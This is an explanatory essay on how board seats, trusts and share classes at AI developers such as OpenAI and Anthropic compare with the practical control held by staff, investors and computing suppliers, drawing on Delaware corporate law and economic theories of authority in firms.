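# Board Seats and Formal Governance Rights versus Operational Control of Frontier AI Systems

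## Boards, shares and the people who run the models

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), build the most capable general-purpose AI models. At both companies, a body with a public mission chooses most or all of the board of directors. At OpenAI this body is a nonprofit foundation, and at Anthropic it is a trust. This arrangement is meant to hold each company to that mission when commercial pressure conflicts with it.

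How far a party with a board seat can direct the company's AI depends on how formal governance rights relate to operational control. A formal governance right is a power written into law, a charter or a contract, such as the power to elect directors, vote on a merger or dismiss a chief executive. Operational control is the practical ability to decide how to train, release, use and shut down an AI system.

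Suppose a charity has the right to fill one of seven seats on a developer's board. The developer is about to release a model that the charity thinks could help people make biological weapons. The charity wants the company to hold the model back, but it would have to go through several steps to make that happen.

### From shareholder to model

OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets the default rules. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, shareholders normally elect the directors every year, with one vote per share, and the candidates with the most votes win even without a majority. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove a director without giving a reason. But shareholders cannot run the business themselves. Only the board has that authority, according to Open Casebook, an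 online law textbook.

The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts a company's business and affairs under the board's direction, unless the charter provides otherwise. In practice, the board sets long-term strategy and hires and fires senior executives, according to the state's guide, *The Delaware Way*. The executives "hire and manage the employees", in the words of Anthropic's announcement of the trust. The employees write the training code, run the models and make many small choices that directors never hear about.

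Most of these powers are over people. Shareholders can replace directors and directors can replace the chief executive, but replacing someone is a slow and imprecise way to change what a model does. The board is the exception because it can also decide business matters itself. It could lawfully resolve not to release a given model, for example. But it would still need the executives to carry out that decision, and it would have depended on them for most of what it knew about the model. The law allows for this dependence and fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees, though *The Delaware Way* adds that directors should read such reports critically.

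### What one director can do, and what takes a majority

The charity's director has more rights than one might expect, nearly all of them rights to receive information and to speak. *So You've Got a Shareholder-Nominated Director, Now What?*, a guide for company lawyers by Katz, Hancock and MacLeod, lists the basic ones: proper notice of meetings, the chance to attend and speak, and the information needed to do the job. The other directors violate a colleague's rights if they hold "shadow" meetings to exclude that person.

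A director can also examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the position. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, where the company must prove that the purpose is improper. Fox Rothschild's *Chancery Addresses Directors' Rights to Inspect Books and Records of Delaware Corporation* (2019) describes how John Schnatter, the founder of the pizza company Papa John's, used this right after losing the post of chief executive. He asked for documents and communications about the ouster and won a court order. On its face, this right also covers the results of a developer's safety tests, since it includes "other corporate records".

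Directors' access to company information has limits. A director may have signed away some access in advance. A special committee of the board can keep its lawyers' advice from directors who are not on the committee. The company can also withhold legally privileged material on a matter where the director is its adversary. In a 2018 case that Katz and colleagues discuss, the media company CBS was considering a merger that its controlling shareholder wanted, and the court let a special committee keep its legal advice from the directors that shareholder had nominated.

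A single director can also obstruct in small ways. A board may act without meeting only if every member consents in writing, so one refusal forces the others to meet and hear the objection. Any director can ask the court to decide whether someone validly holds office as a director or officer.

The charity's director can vote against the release alone and have the minutes record it, but stopping the release takes a majority. By default, a seven-seat board needs four directors for a quorum and decides by a majority of those present, so the director needs two or three allies, depending on how many attend. A majority can also dismiss the chief executive, set up a committee or adopt a rule about which models the company may release.

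A company's charter can give some directors more votes than others. Under Anthropic's charter as it stood before the company's stock market listing, the chief executive could break a tied board vote, according to the forum post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

A director nominated by one shareholder owes a *fiduciary duty*, a legal obligation to act for someone else's benefit, to the company and all its shareholders. In Delaware, this consists of a duty of loyalty, to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders, and a duty of care, to make informed decisions. The charity may choose a director who shares its fears about biological weapons, but that director has to vote based on a judgment about the company, not on the charity's instructions.

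### Legal forms for a company with a mission

That duty makes it awkward for an ordinary corporation to give up profit to benefit outsiders. A *public benefit corporation* is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic both take this form. The public benefit in Anthropic's charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

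The public benefit corporation form gives directors wide discretion. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a director who balances the company's competing interests has done enough if the decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board could therefore withhold a lucrative model with little risk of losing in court, or release a worrying one with only slightly more. Directors owe no duty to the public on account of its interest in the company's stated benefit, and only shareholders above a minimum stake can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. Anthropic concedes that the form lets directors weigh the public interest without making them answerable to the public, and it added a trust for that reason.

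A *share class* is a category of stock with its own votes and its own claim on the company's money, and the two need not go together. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed ahead of its listing, describes five classes:

- Class A is the ordinary stock that the public can buy, with one vote per share.
- Class N has the same economic rights and no votes, except where the law requires them. Its holders are mainly strategic business partners.
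- Class T belongs to the trust and elects a majority of the board. It carries no economic rights.
- Class F belongs to a company that the co-founders own. It has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no economic rights.
- Class E goes to employees other than the co-founders, who vote with it only on certain limited matters. It has no economic rights either.

A firm can invest billions of dollars in Anthropic and have no say in choosing its directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no claim on the profits, chooses most of them.

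OpenAI separates equity from voting power through a *nonprofit parent*, a charity that controls a business. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that this parent, the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the commercial company's equity yet appoints and removes all of its directors. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, so largely the same people govern both the parent and the business it oversees.

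Anthropic's trust is a *purpose trust*. In an ordinary private trust, trustees hold property for particular people, who can sue them for managing it badly. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose instead. Traditional common law recognised such trusts only if the purpose was charitable, but Delaware allows any declared purpose that is "not impossible of attainment", under a statute its General Assembly amended in 2025. People have used purpose trusts to keep car collections together and to maintain cryogenically preserved pets, according to Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025). Because there are no beneficiaries to sue the trustees, the law lets the trust's founding document or a court appoint an "enforcer" to hold them to the purpose.

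Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who drafted Anthropic's trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust's purpose mirrors the company's own. Trustees are one step further from the models than directors are. They choose directors, who then have to win the vote, instruct the executives and check that their instructions were followed. Anthropic said at the outset that it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions.

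A *board observer* has the weakest position in a boardroom. Observers may attend meetings and ask questions but have no vote. They owe the company no fiduciary duty, and they see only what a contract entitles them to see. Gasaway and Winter note in *The Board Observer* that these contracts often exclude legal advice and trade secrets. At an AI developer, the trade secret exclusion could cover a lot, since much of what matters about a model's training is a trade secret. Paul Christiano, who became a director of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, is a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial company.

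### The levers of operational control

Formal governance rights, such as board seats, give their holders no direct control over a model. A model is stored as a file of learned numbers called *weights*, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it. What the model does depends on a few practical matters, and most of the people who control them are not directors.

| Lever | What its holder can do | Who usually holds it |
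|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run, copy, alter or delete the model | Research and infrastructure staff with access to the servers |
| Training instructions | Shape what the model will do and what it will refuse | Research staff and their managers |
| Release decision | Offer the model to customers or hold it back | The chief executive or a delegate, on advice from safety staff |
| Internal use | Put the model to work inside the company, before any release or without one | Research and engineering managers |
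| Computing power | Supply, ration or cut off the chips | Outside suppliers, and the executives who divide up the capacity |
| Security credentials | Grant or withdraw access to the systems that hold the model | Security and infrastructure staff |

Practice surely differs between companies, and outsiders have trouble checking. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed because companies have to disclose so little. The rows on weights, training instructions, internal use and credentials describe how technology companies generally divide the work. Release and computing power are better documented.

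Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a new model, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. However, a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general allows the board's Safety and Security Committee to halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. A director who sits on that committee therefore has a say over model releases specifically, as well as over the business in general.

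Anthropic's arrangements are less clear. Stokel-Walker reports that Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, found no explicit mandate in the company's prospectus for it to defer to the board on releases. The company's safety policy does require board approval in some cases. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the 2026 version by the research institute GovAI, the board and the trust must both approve when the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what is already out there.

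Outside firms often control part of an AI company's computing power. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on Anthropic's prospectus, reports that Broadcom supplies the company with equipment, offers it financing to help pay for that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November 2026. Google bought about $10 billion of stock and has agreed to provide up to $10 billion more in financing if certain conditions are met. A compute partner of this kind may have no vote and still control something the models need to run.

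Suppose the charity's director wins the argument and the board votes to dismiss the chief executive and stop the release. The chief executive is legally out once the resolution takes effect, but their login works until someone on the security team disables it, and the model stays on its release schedule until an engineer removes it. Both steps are usually routine and done within the hour, because employees follow the people the law puts in charge. The court can also settle any dispute over who holds office. But officers can resign at any time, and in practice so can engineers. If enough of them refuse to cooperate, the board may have no one to carry out its decision, even though its legal rights are unchanged.

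### Two companies and three views

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, Altman returned, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can choose four of the company's seven directors. Since the company's listing in November 2026, the Trust has shared voting power with the founders. The founders' special stock gives them control of general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

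Observers of these companies hold three main views. The first is that board seats and trusts give real power, because whoever can replace the directors can replace the chief executive, and everyone lower down knows it. The second is that real authority, meaning effective say over a decision regardless of who has the legal right to make it, lies with the staff, investors and computing suppliers who can refuse to cooperate. The third is that the formal powers may be real, but using them defeats their purpose, because a board that acts against its own company may wreck it or send its staff to a less cautious competitor. This third view is compatible with either of the others, and the disagreement is partly over which kind of failure to expect.

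## The case that board seats and trusts give real power

Anthropic and the lawyers who drafted its trust have made the fullest case that board seats and trusts give real power, though they have a stake in that view. They assume that ordinary corporate law works as intended, in that directors mostly serve whoever elects them, and they propose to change who elects them.

### Whom directors answer to

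When it announced the Trust in 2023, Anthropic explained that three things tie directors to shareholders: elections, the threat of lawsuits and, often, pay in stock. Customers, workers and suppliers have none of these holds on directors, but they can bargain with the company over prices and terms, which the general public can't do. If someone uses a model to attack a power grid, the people who lose their electricity had no contract with the developer and no chance to demand better safeguards. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an *externality*. Anthropic expected AI to produce unusually large externalities before the law had adapted to them.

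Public benefit status lets directors weigh the interests of outsiders, but it is "a flexibility, not a mandate", as Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told Time in 2024. A director who uses that flexibility against the shareholders' wishes can still lose the seat at the next election.

Anthropic added what it called "a different kind of stockholder", a Trust that votes for directors but has no money at stake. Directors elected by the Trust have to satisfy trustees who care about the company's stated mission. Morley and colleagues describe the arrangement as fine-tuning because it leaves the rest of corporate law unchanged. They also don't expect constant conflict with investors. They report the founders' theory that safety and profit mostly go together, because a company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. The Trust is there for cases where the two conflict.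 Anthropic's example is that trustees can make sure the company's leaders have reason to test future models for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against hostile states, when they might otherwise rush to be first to market.

This changes only one of the three ties, the power to elect and remove directors. The Trust's directors still owe fiduciary duties to the shareholders, and Time concluded that they would face much the same incentives as their colleagues and could probably not do anything as drastic as OpenAI's board did in 2023. Time seems right about the incentives, but its second conclusion goes further than the law supports. Directors must take investors' losses seriously, but they don't have to keep a chief executive they distrust, and Delaware law gives the directors of a public benefit corporation wide discretion.

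### Acts that need the board

The view also rests on what a company cannot lawfully do without its directors. In Delaware, a merger, a sale of substantially all the assets, a new issue of shares and a change to the charter all require a board resolution, and most also need a shareholder vote. At nearly every company, the board also chooses and dismisses the chief executive. Each of these decisions affects what models the company builds and how it treats them, even though none involves working on a model directly.

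Replacing the chief executive has the widest effects. The chief executive appoints the heads of research and safety and decides how much computing power goes to testing. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer also make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is good enough for a model to go ahead. The board has to approve only some of these assessments, so it influences the others mainly by choosing who judges them. A more cautious chief executive would hire different people and set different deadlines, and the effects would build up over several years because each model draws on the data, tools and staff behind the last one.

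Whoever buys an AI developer gets its weights, staff and supply contracts, and can then rewrite its safety policy. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter to illustrate the board's role in a sale. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police a public forum, Gadinis argues, they would have breached their duties by turning him down, because his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation. Public benefit status gives directors more freedom to refuse, so an AI developer's board could reject a high bid from a buyer who planned to remove a model's safeguards.

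A board's power to issue shares affects what a company can train, because share issues pay for computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the money Anthropic has raised at $141 billion and its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Under the charter in force before the listing, a simple majority of the board could issue already authorised shares, as loops notes. Directors could therefore slow the company's growth by refusing to issue shares, or influence who owned it by issuing them. They can also use shares for the mission directly. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a fund for public purposes, subject to shareholders' approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline.

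### Power before the vote

Boards rarely dismiss chief executives or turn down buyers, so the case that board seats and trusts give real power depends on these powers having an effect even when boards don't use them. A chief executive whom the board can dismiss has good reason to work out what the directors will tolerate and stay within it before anyone calls a vote. The people who report to the chief executive have a similar reason to do the same. Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers make this argument explicitly, though Anthropic's language of "incentives" hints at it.

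Suppose a chief executive wants to release a model in March, but four of the seven directors have made it clear that they expect staff to finish testing whether it helps with biological weapons first. The tests will run until May. The chief executive could still propose March and risk a refusal or worse, but proposing May is easier. The board approves the May plan unanimously, and the minutes record a routine decision. The March date appears in a few old drafts, if anywhere, so an outsider reading the minutes would think the directors had no influence on the timing.

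Power of this kind would be hard to see even at a very open company, and Anthropic kept the Trust's founding agreement private for three years. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, still described the Trust as able to fill the board and block major decisions under undisclosed terms. Anthropic filed the agreement with its prospectus four days later. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the trustees also advise the company's leaders on major decisions. Private conversations leave even less of a record than votes. Anthropic's annual Public Benefit Report (2026) does end with a commentary from the Trust, but the company publishes that report itself.

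A sceptic can reply that a right nobody has used proves nothing, since a trust with no power would look the same. On the public record, the sceptic is correct, because boardrooms would be quiet whether executives were deferring to the directors or ignoring them. Defenders can answer that many legal powers have influence even when they are rarely used. Most lawsuits settle, on terms that depend on what each side thinks a judge would decide, so the rarity of trials does not show that judges are powerless. But judges decide enough cases for the parties to know roughly what to expect. Anthropic's executives and directors have less to go on, since no Anthropic board has ever dismissed a chief executive, and Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor who advised the company on its structure, told Time that nothing exactly like the Trust had been tried before.

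The comparison with judges therefore shows only that an unused power can matter. Several kinds of evidence could help show whether this one does.

The most direct evidence of a board's power would be board papers and drafts showing that managers changed or dropped a proposal after learning what the directors thought. Outsiders seldom see these documents, though a court or regulator could demand them.

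The Trust gained its board seats in stages, which offers another way to test whether executives respond to its power. In 2024 Time reported that the Trust was due to go from one seat on a five-member board to two that July and three that November. If executives respond to the Trust's power, they should have become more careful about its concerns as those dates approached. But the company was growing so fast that it would be hard to separate the Trust's effect from everything else.

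Disagreements would be better evidence of the Trust's influence than dates. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes when public benefit becomes costly. A costly delay would be good evidence of that influence if the executives had argued against it, but no evidence if they had wanted it themselves. These cases are particularly hard to distinguish at Anthropic because its founders set up the Trust and profess the same mission, so a cautious decision could easily be their own.

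Investors' and lawyers' concern about the right also suggests that it carries power, since few people would guard against a body that could do nothing. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Anthropic's investors and clients spent the weekend asking Israel whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. Morley and colleagues included a way for a supermajority of shareholders to change the Trust without the trustees' consent, which they describe as a safeguard for shareholders. This is evidence that investors and lawyers took the Trust seriously, although it doesn't show that anyone trained or released a model differently because of it.

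If executives skipped a required approval, the directors found out, and everyone kept their jobs, that would count heavily against the view that fear of the board makes managers follow the rules.

Israel told the worried investors that what happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. His answer is awkward for the defenders, because the argument from anticipation depends on Anthropic's executives believing that something like it could. They may still believe this, since a general counsel calming investors during a rival's crisis had every reason to stress stability, and the Trust had not yet elected any directors. Still, a company can't comfortably assure investors that the board will never turn on its managers if it also tells the public that this possibility keeps them careful.

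### What has to hold for the view to work

The prospect of board intervention affects executives only if they expect the directors to find out what they are doing, object to it and act on the objection.

Directors and trustees depend on the company for information. The trustees can request whatever they reasonably need, but Morley and colleagues note that the company may withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid effort far out of proportion to the information's value. These exceptions are sensible, but the company is also best placed to apply them too broadly. If directors know only what executives tell them, an executive who fears their reaction to a plan can alter the report instead of the plan.

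The Trust's design strictly limits trustees' financial interest in Anthropic. They hold no equity, as Anthropic (2026) stressed when the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined them, but they can have other ties to the company. In August 2026 the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, Kahn reports. One such move proves little, but a trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason not to antagonise the people who would offer it. The Trust's control of the board has also weakened another check on the company, because it makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and so exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

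The Trust's willingness to act is harder to judge from outside. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and adds that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Its first members included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. By October 2026 the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a security think tank, a central banker and an astrophysicist. They may well be tougher than specialists on a chief executive who misled the board, but they would probably rely more on others to tell them that a model was dangerous. One of the Trust's four board seats was also empty then, which left three Trust directors and three others and gave the chief executive the casting vote.

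Finally, other people have to go along with the board's decision. Sharma proposes testing whether a company has the authority to pause, the money to sustain a delay, and consequences for anyone who bypasses the rules. To test the second, the finance chief would model a 90-day delay before each launch, including ongoing computing bills, obligations to customers, and the effects on cash and staff pay. By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, which would cover a 90-day pause, though its computing commitments would make a much longer one painful.

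But money and written rules don't guarantee that staff will cooperate. The threat of dismissal works on a chief executive only if staff would keep working under a successor, so a chief executive who expects them to quit in protest has much less reason to worry about what the board wants.

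## The case that staff, investors and computing suppliers hold the power

The second main view is that real authority lies with the staff, investors and suppliers who can refuse to cooperate. It draws on two lines of economic theory, about who knows enough to decide and who can leave without losing too much.

### Who knows enough to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior who has the legal right to decide and a subordinate who does the groundwork, with a board and its management as one example. The superior and subordinate choose among several projects without knowing at first which are good. Each puts effort into finding out and ends up knowing either everything or nothing about the projects.

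A board that is informed about the available projects picks the one it likes best. If only management is informed, the board approves whatever management proposes, because some projects would be disasters and the board can't tell which. Management then has real authority without the legal right to decide. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

Suppose the board is informed with probability 0.3 and management with probability 0.8, independently of each other. The board makes its own decision in the 30% of cases where it is informed. Otherwise it relies on management, whose choice prevails in 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, of all cases. In the remaining 14%, neither is informed and nothing happens. Management therefore gets its way almost twice as often as the board, even though the board has an undisputed right to decide everything.

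The figures change if the board doubles its chance of being informed:

| | Board informed | Management informed | Board decides | Management's choice prevails | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.8 | 30% | 56% | 14% |
| Board learns more, management works as hard | 0.6 | 0.8 | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| Board learns more, management works less | 0.6 | 0.46 | 60% | 18% | 22% |

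The last row accounts for management making less effort when the board is better informed. Management has to work to learn about projects, and it gets its favourite only when the board is uninformed. In the model, management keeps working until the burden of a little more effort equals the expected reward, (1 − *E*) × *b*, where *E* is the board's chance of being informed and *b* is what the favourite project is worth to management. When *E* rises from 0.3 to 0.6, this reward falls from 0.7*b* to 0.4*b*. If effort falls in the same proportion, management's chance of being informed drops from 0.8 to about 0.46.

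A board can therefore end up worse off by learning more. Here it gets its own choice in 30 more cases out of 100 but gives up management's choice in about 38. The board loses overall if management's favourites are worth, on average, more than about 80% as much to it as its own. A board that distrusts management would still choose to learn more.

Boards have only partial control over how much they know. Aghion and Tirole find that subordinates gain real authority when superiors have too much to supervise, when decisions are urgent, and when several superiors must agree before they can intervene. Part-time directors of a company racing to release its next AI model face at least the first two conditions. Management may also prefer to keep the board uninformed. In Aghion and Tirole's model, management volunteers background information only if the board's favourite project is valuable enough to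 management. If management is informed 80% of the time, that project must be worth more than 80% as much to management as its own favourite.

Appointing experts to the board narrows the knowledge gap between directors and founders but doesn't close it. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, points out that even a director with the founders' training won't have spent months or years on the company's specific problem. This can make a mission-minded director too strict as well as too lenient. If the founders correctly say that a feature is harmless, a director who suspects their motives and can't check the claim may still block it.

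In one respect, however, a board can have more power than the model implies. In the model, an uninformed board approves management's proposal because it prefers management's favourite project to nothing, but a board worried about biological weapons may prefer nothing. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that if one of the plausible projects would harm the superior, the superior can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate produces evidence that rules that project out. This works only if the superior can verify the evidence. Test results that an outside laboratory can reproduce would qualify, but a researcher's impression that an AI model is behaving oddly would not.

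### Resources that a company cannot own

In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, an informed board always gets its way. The model leaves out resignation because no decision in it makes the subordinate worse off than doing nothing would. It can therefore explain why a board approves things it shouldn't, but not why a board that knows what it wants fails to get it.

*Power in a Theory of the Firm* (Rajan and Zingales, 1998) traces power inside a firm to access to *critical resources*, the things the firm can't produce without, whereas economists had mostly traced it to ownership. In their account, someone who works with such a resource and builds skills around it gains power even if somebody else owns it.

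People are the main resource that nobody else can own. *The Firm as a Collection of Assets*, by the economist John Moore, starts from the fact that nobody can buy or sell human capital (people's skills and knowledge). Owners influence workers indirectly, by controlling the physical assets the workers need. An AI developer can own its weights and chips, and can get a court to protect them, but it can't own its researchers or what they know, such as why the last training run failed.

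In a later article, *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, Rajan and Zingales use the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi to illustrate the problem. Institutional investors disliked the agency's direction and tried to discipline its chairman, Maurice Saatchi, by cutting his pay. He left and took many senior executives and some important clients with him. The investors kept all their legal rights, but over a much smaller business. Saatchi's talent was only part of his leverage. Colleagues and clients were used to working with him and would have been much less productive without him, so control of one scarce resource gave him control of several others.

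### When a threat to leave is credible

A threat to resign moves a board only if the board believes it and would rather concede than have it carried out. One engineer's threat seldom meets either condition. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, observe that a firm's owner can dismiss its workers selectively, while a customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm. A researcher who quits alone loses access to the weights, chips and colleagues, while the company loses one researcher. If most of the researchers quit, the company is left with equipment and a model that few people know how to improve.

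Staff can exert power by leaving only if enough of them leave together, and the number needed depends on their roles. Losing twenty people who can keep a large training run going may matter more than losing several hundred in sales.

Staff who threaten to quit also need somewhere to go. Suppose a researcher's unvested shares are worth $2 million while the company is intact and $400,000 if most of the staff leave, and a rival offers a package worth $1 million. Leaving alone would cost the researcher $1 million, so a threat to do so isn't credible. But if most colleagues are leaving, the researcher gains $600,000 by going too. Each person will therefore do what they expect the others to do. An open letter like the one OpenAI's staff signed in November 2023 can be so effective because people can see how many others have signed before anyone has to resign. But if the rival wants only a few stars,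 the rest are better off staying and keeping their $400,000, so only those few can credibly threaten to leave.

Finally, the group has to be able to resume its work at the new employer. That employer needs enough chips and data, and the leavers can't lawfully take the weights or code. Rajan and Zingales note that when a firm innovates quickly, the technology a departing group knows may be obsolete by the time the group has rebuilt its organisation. An AI developer that loses staff faces a similar problem, because the weights left behind also go out of date if nobody remains to train their successor.

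A licence can remove this obstacle for staff who leave. Weiss describes deals in which Amazon hired staff from the start-up Adept and licensed its technology, as Google did with Character.AI and Microsoft with Inflection. The licence fees went towards repaying the start-ups' investors. Lawyers call such a deal a *reverse acquihire*. The new employer gets the people and the know-how without buying the company. Unless it already holds a licence, though, the company has to grant one, and a hostile board could refuse.

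Individual departures are fairly common. Investors had just put $2 billion into the AI company Thinking Machines when one of its co-founders, Andrew Tulloch, left for Meta, according to Axios' *Venture capital faces new challenge from AI founders* (2025). His departure shows that investors have little control over whether the people they fund stay, but it doesn't show that he could have overturned a board decision by threatening to leave.

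### Money, founders and staff with shares

Many legal scholars apply this reasoning to AI developers and expect a board with a public mission to give in to commercial pressure. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) call this the "standard critique" of such boards, though their own worry is different.

Tallarita (2023) argued in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, a few weeks after Altman's dismissal and return, that AI developers need enormous sums and investors want profits. Matteo Gatti adds, in a review for the law journal Jotwell, that even if lawyers could write a charter that completely prevented a company from putting profit first, investors would favour rivals with vaguer charters. The strict company would then struggle to raise money. Tallarita also argues that an investor with no vote can instead hire the company's staff, which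 is close to buying the company without paying its shareholders. The company's charter doesn't bind its talent and knowledge once they are "acquired and redeployed" elsewhere.

Weiss explains that venture capitalists can apply pressure because they usually pay in stages, so a start-up needs their approval each time it runs low on cash. If they decline, it can look for money elsewhere, but other investors will wonder why. Technology companies can ration computing power as well as cash, and many of them want something other than a return on their shares. Deals that included corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the capital that went into generative AI start-ups in 2023, up to mid-October. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11% put financial goals ahead of strategic ones such as early access to technology. An investor with strategic goals might press for faster releases even if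 the charter capped its profits.

Weiss also shows why a completely sincere controller might give in to an investor. In the example, an investor threatens to withhold money, which would close a start-up, unless it releases its product at once without a safety feature that would add 10 to the product's value to society. Closing the company is worth 0, so the controller might give in if the product would still benefit society without the feature.

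| Value without the feature | Value with it | What the controller would do if free to choose | What the controller does under the threat | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Release nothing (0) | Release nothing (0) | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature (5) | Let the company close (0) | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature (15) | Release without the feature (5) | 10 |

The investor's threat does the most damage in the last case, where the product is good for society even without the feature. The controller has the most to lose there, which gives the investor the most leverage. Only a controller who would refuse any avoidable risk, regardless of the consequences, could ignore the threat, and Weiss thinks such a controller would serve society badly in other ways.

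Founders can also threaten to leave. Early investors often choose a start-up for its founding team, so a founder's departure can leave them with what Weiss calls an "empty shell". A founder who quits over a safety policy can therefore endanger the company about as much as an investor who stops funding it.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned chapter in the Harvard Law Review (2025), offers a reason why ordinary staff would side with investors against a cautious board. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to give up their social commitments, partly because directors fear a takeover by someone who would run the business more profitably. OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against pressure from shareholders, but both also paid staff and technology partners in shares. This created what the chapter calls "superstakeholders",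 who want profit as much as any shareholder does and whom the company can't function without.

Payment in shares gives employees a reason to favor risky products, because they gain a great deal if the products succeed. Employees on a fixed salary gain little from such a product and may lose their jobs if it goes wrong. When OpenAI employees sold shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital in early 2024, the price valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. AI researchers also have less reason than most workers to fear layoffs, because rivals are eager to hire them.

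The chapter discusses two remedies, both of which have problems. A company could make some of its staff's shares depend on meeting safety goals, but someone would have to measure safety, and awards typically pay out after three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear. The company could instead pay staff in cash, raised through loans that become more expensive if it abandons its mission. That requires lenders who care about the mission, and according to the chapter there are probably too few of them.

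The chapter's account of motives is less well supported than its account of leverage. It is openly speculative about what happened inside OpenAI, and a large shareholding doesn't prove that anyone acted because of money. Employees may trust their chief executive or think the board is wrong. They could also threaten to leave over a reckless release, and under the theory of critical resources they would have just as much power if they did.

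The chapter also assumes that these companies are private, but Anthropic no longer is. Once employees can sell their shares on the stock market, those who do have less money tied to the share price and less reason to stay.

### What each group stands to lose

Staff, investors and suppliers also depend on the company, which is a difficulty for all these arguments. Weiss's investor gains power by threatening to destroy its own investment. A controller who thought the investor was bluffing might refuse to give in, and would often be right. The threat is also weaker against a company with other sources of money. Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026), a law firm's memo on venture financing, describes founders of sought-after AI companies getting terms that investors would refuse in a less competitive market. Anthropic has enough cash on hand that no single investor could quickly leave it short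 of money by withholding funds.

Suppliers have more immediate leverage, because a developer can operate on its cash reserves for a while but can't run a model without chips. According to *Amoral Drift*, Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. But a supplier that cut off a developer of OpenAI's size would lose one of its largest customers, and any shares it held in the developer would fall. How far a supplier could go depends on its contract and on how soon each side could find a replacement.

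Staff have reason to stay because leaving means giving up the company's weights and computing power, and shares they haven't yet earned. Rajan and Zingales recommend such *delayed vesting* to hold a firm together. It works well against a rival who tries to hire people one at a time, but badly when a board makes a drastic decision that seems likely to ruin the company, because the unvested shares then lose much of their value. In the earlier example, the researcher's incentive to stay falls from $2 million to $400,000 just when the board most needs to keep people. Rajan and Zingales acknowledge that widely held shares keep people together partly because everyone expects the firm to succeed, so a misstep can give competitors an opening.

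This mutual dependence counts against the strongest form of the view, that directors with a public mission are "largely symbolic" (Levine Schnur and Ofir, quoted by Fried and Reiter). Investors need the board to issue new shares, and a rival that wants the technology as well as the staff may need the board to license it. The staff's position could also weaken as AI systems take over more of the research, since a company can own those systems.

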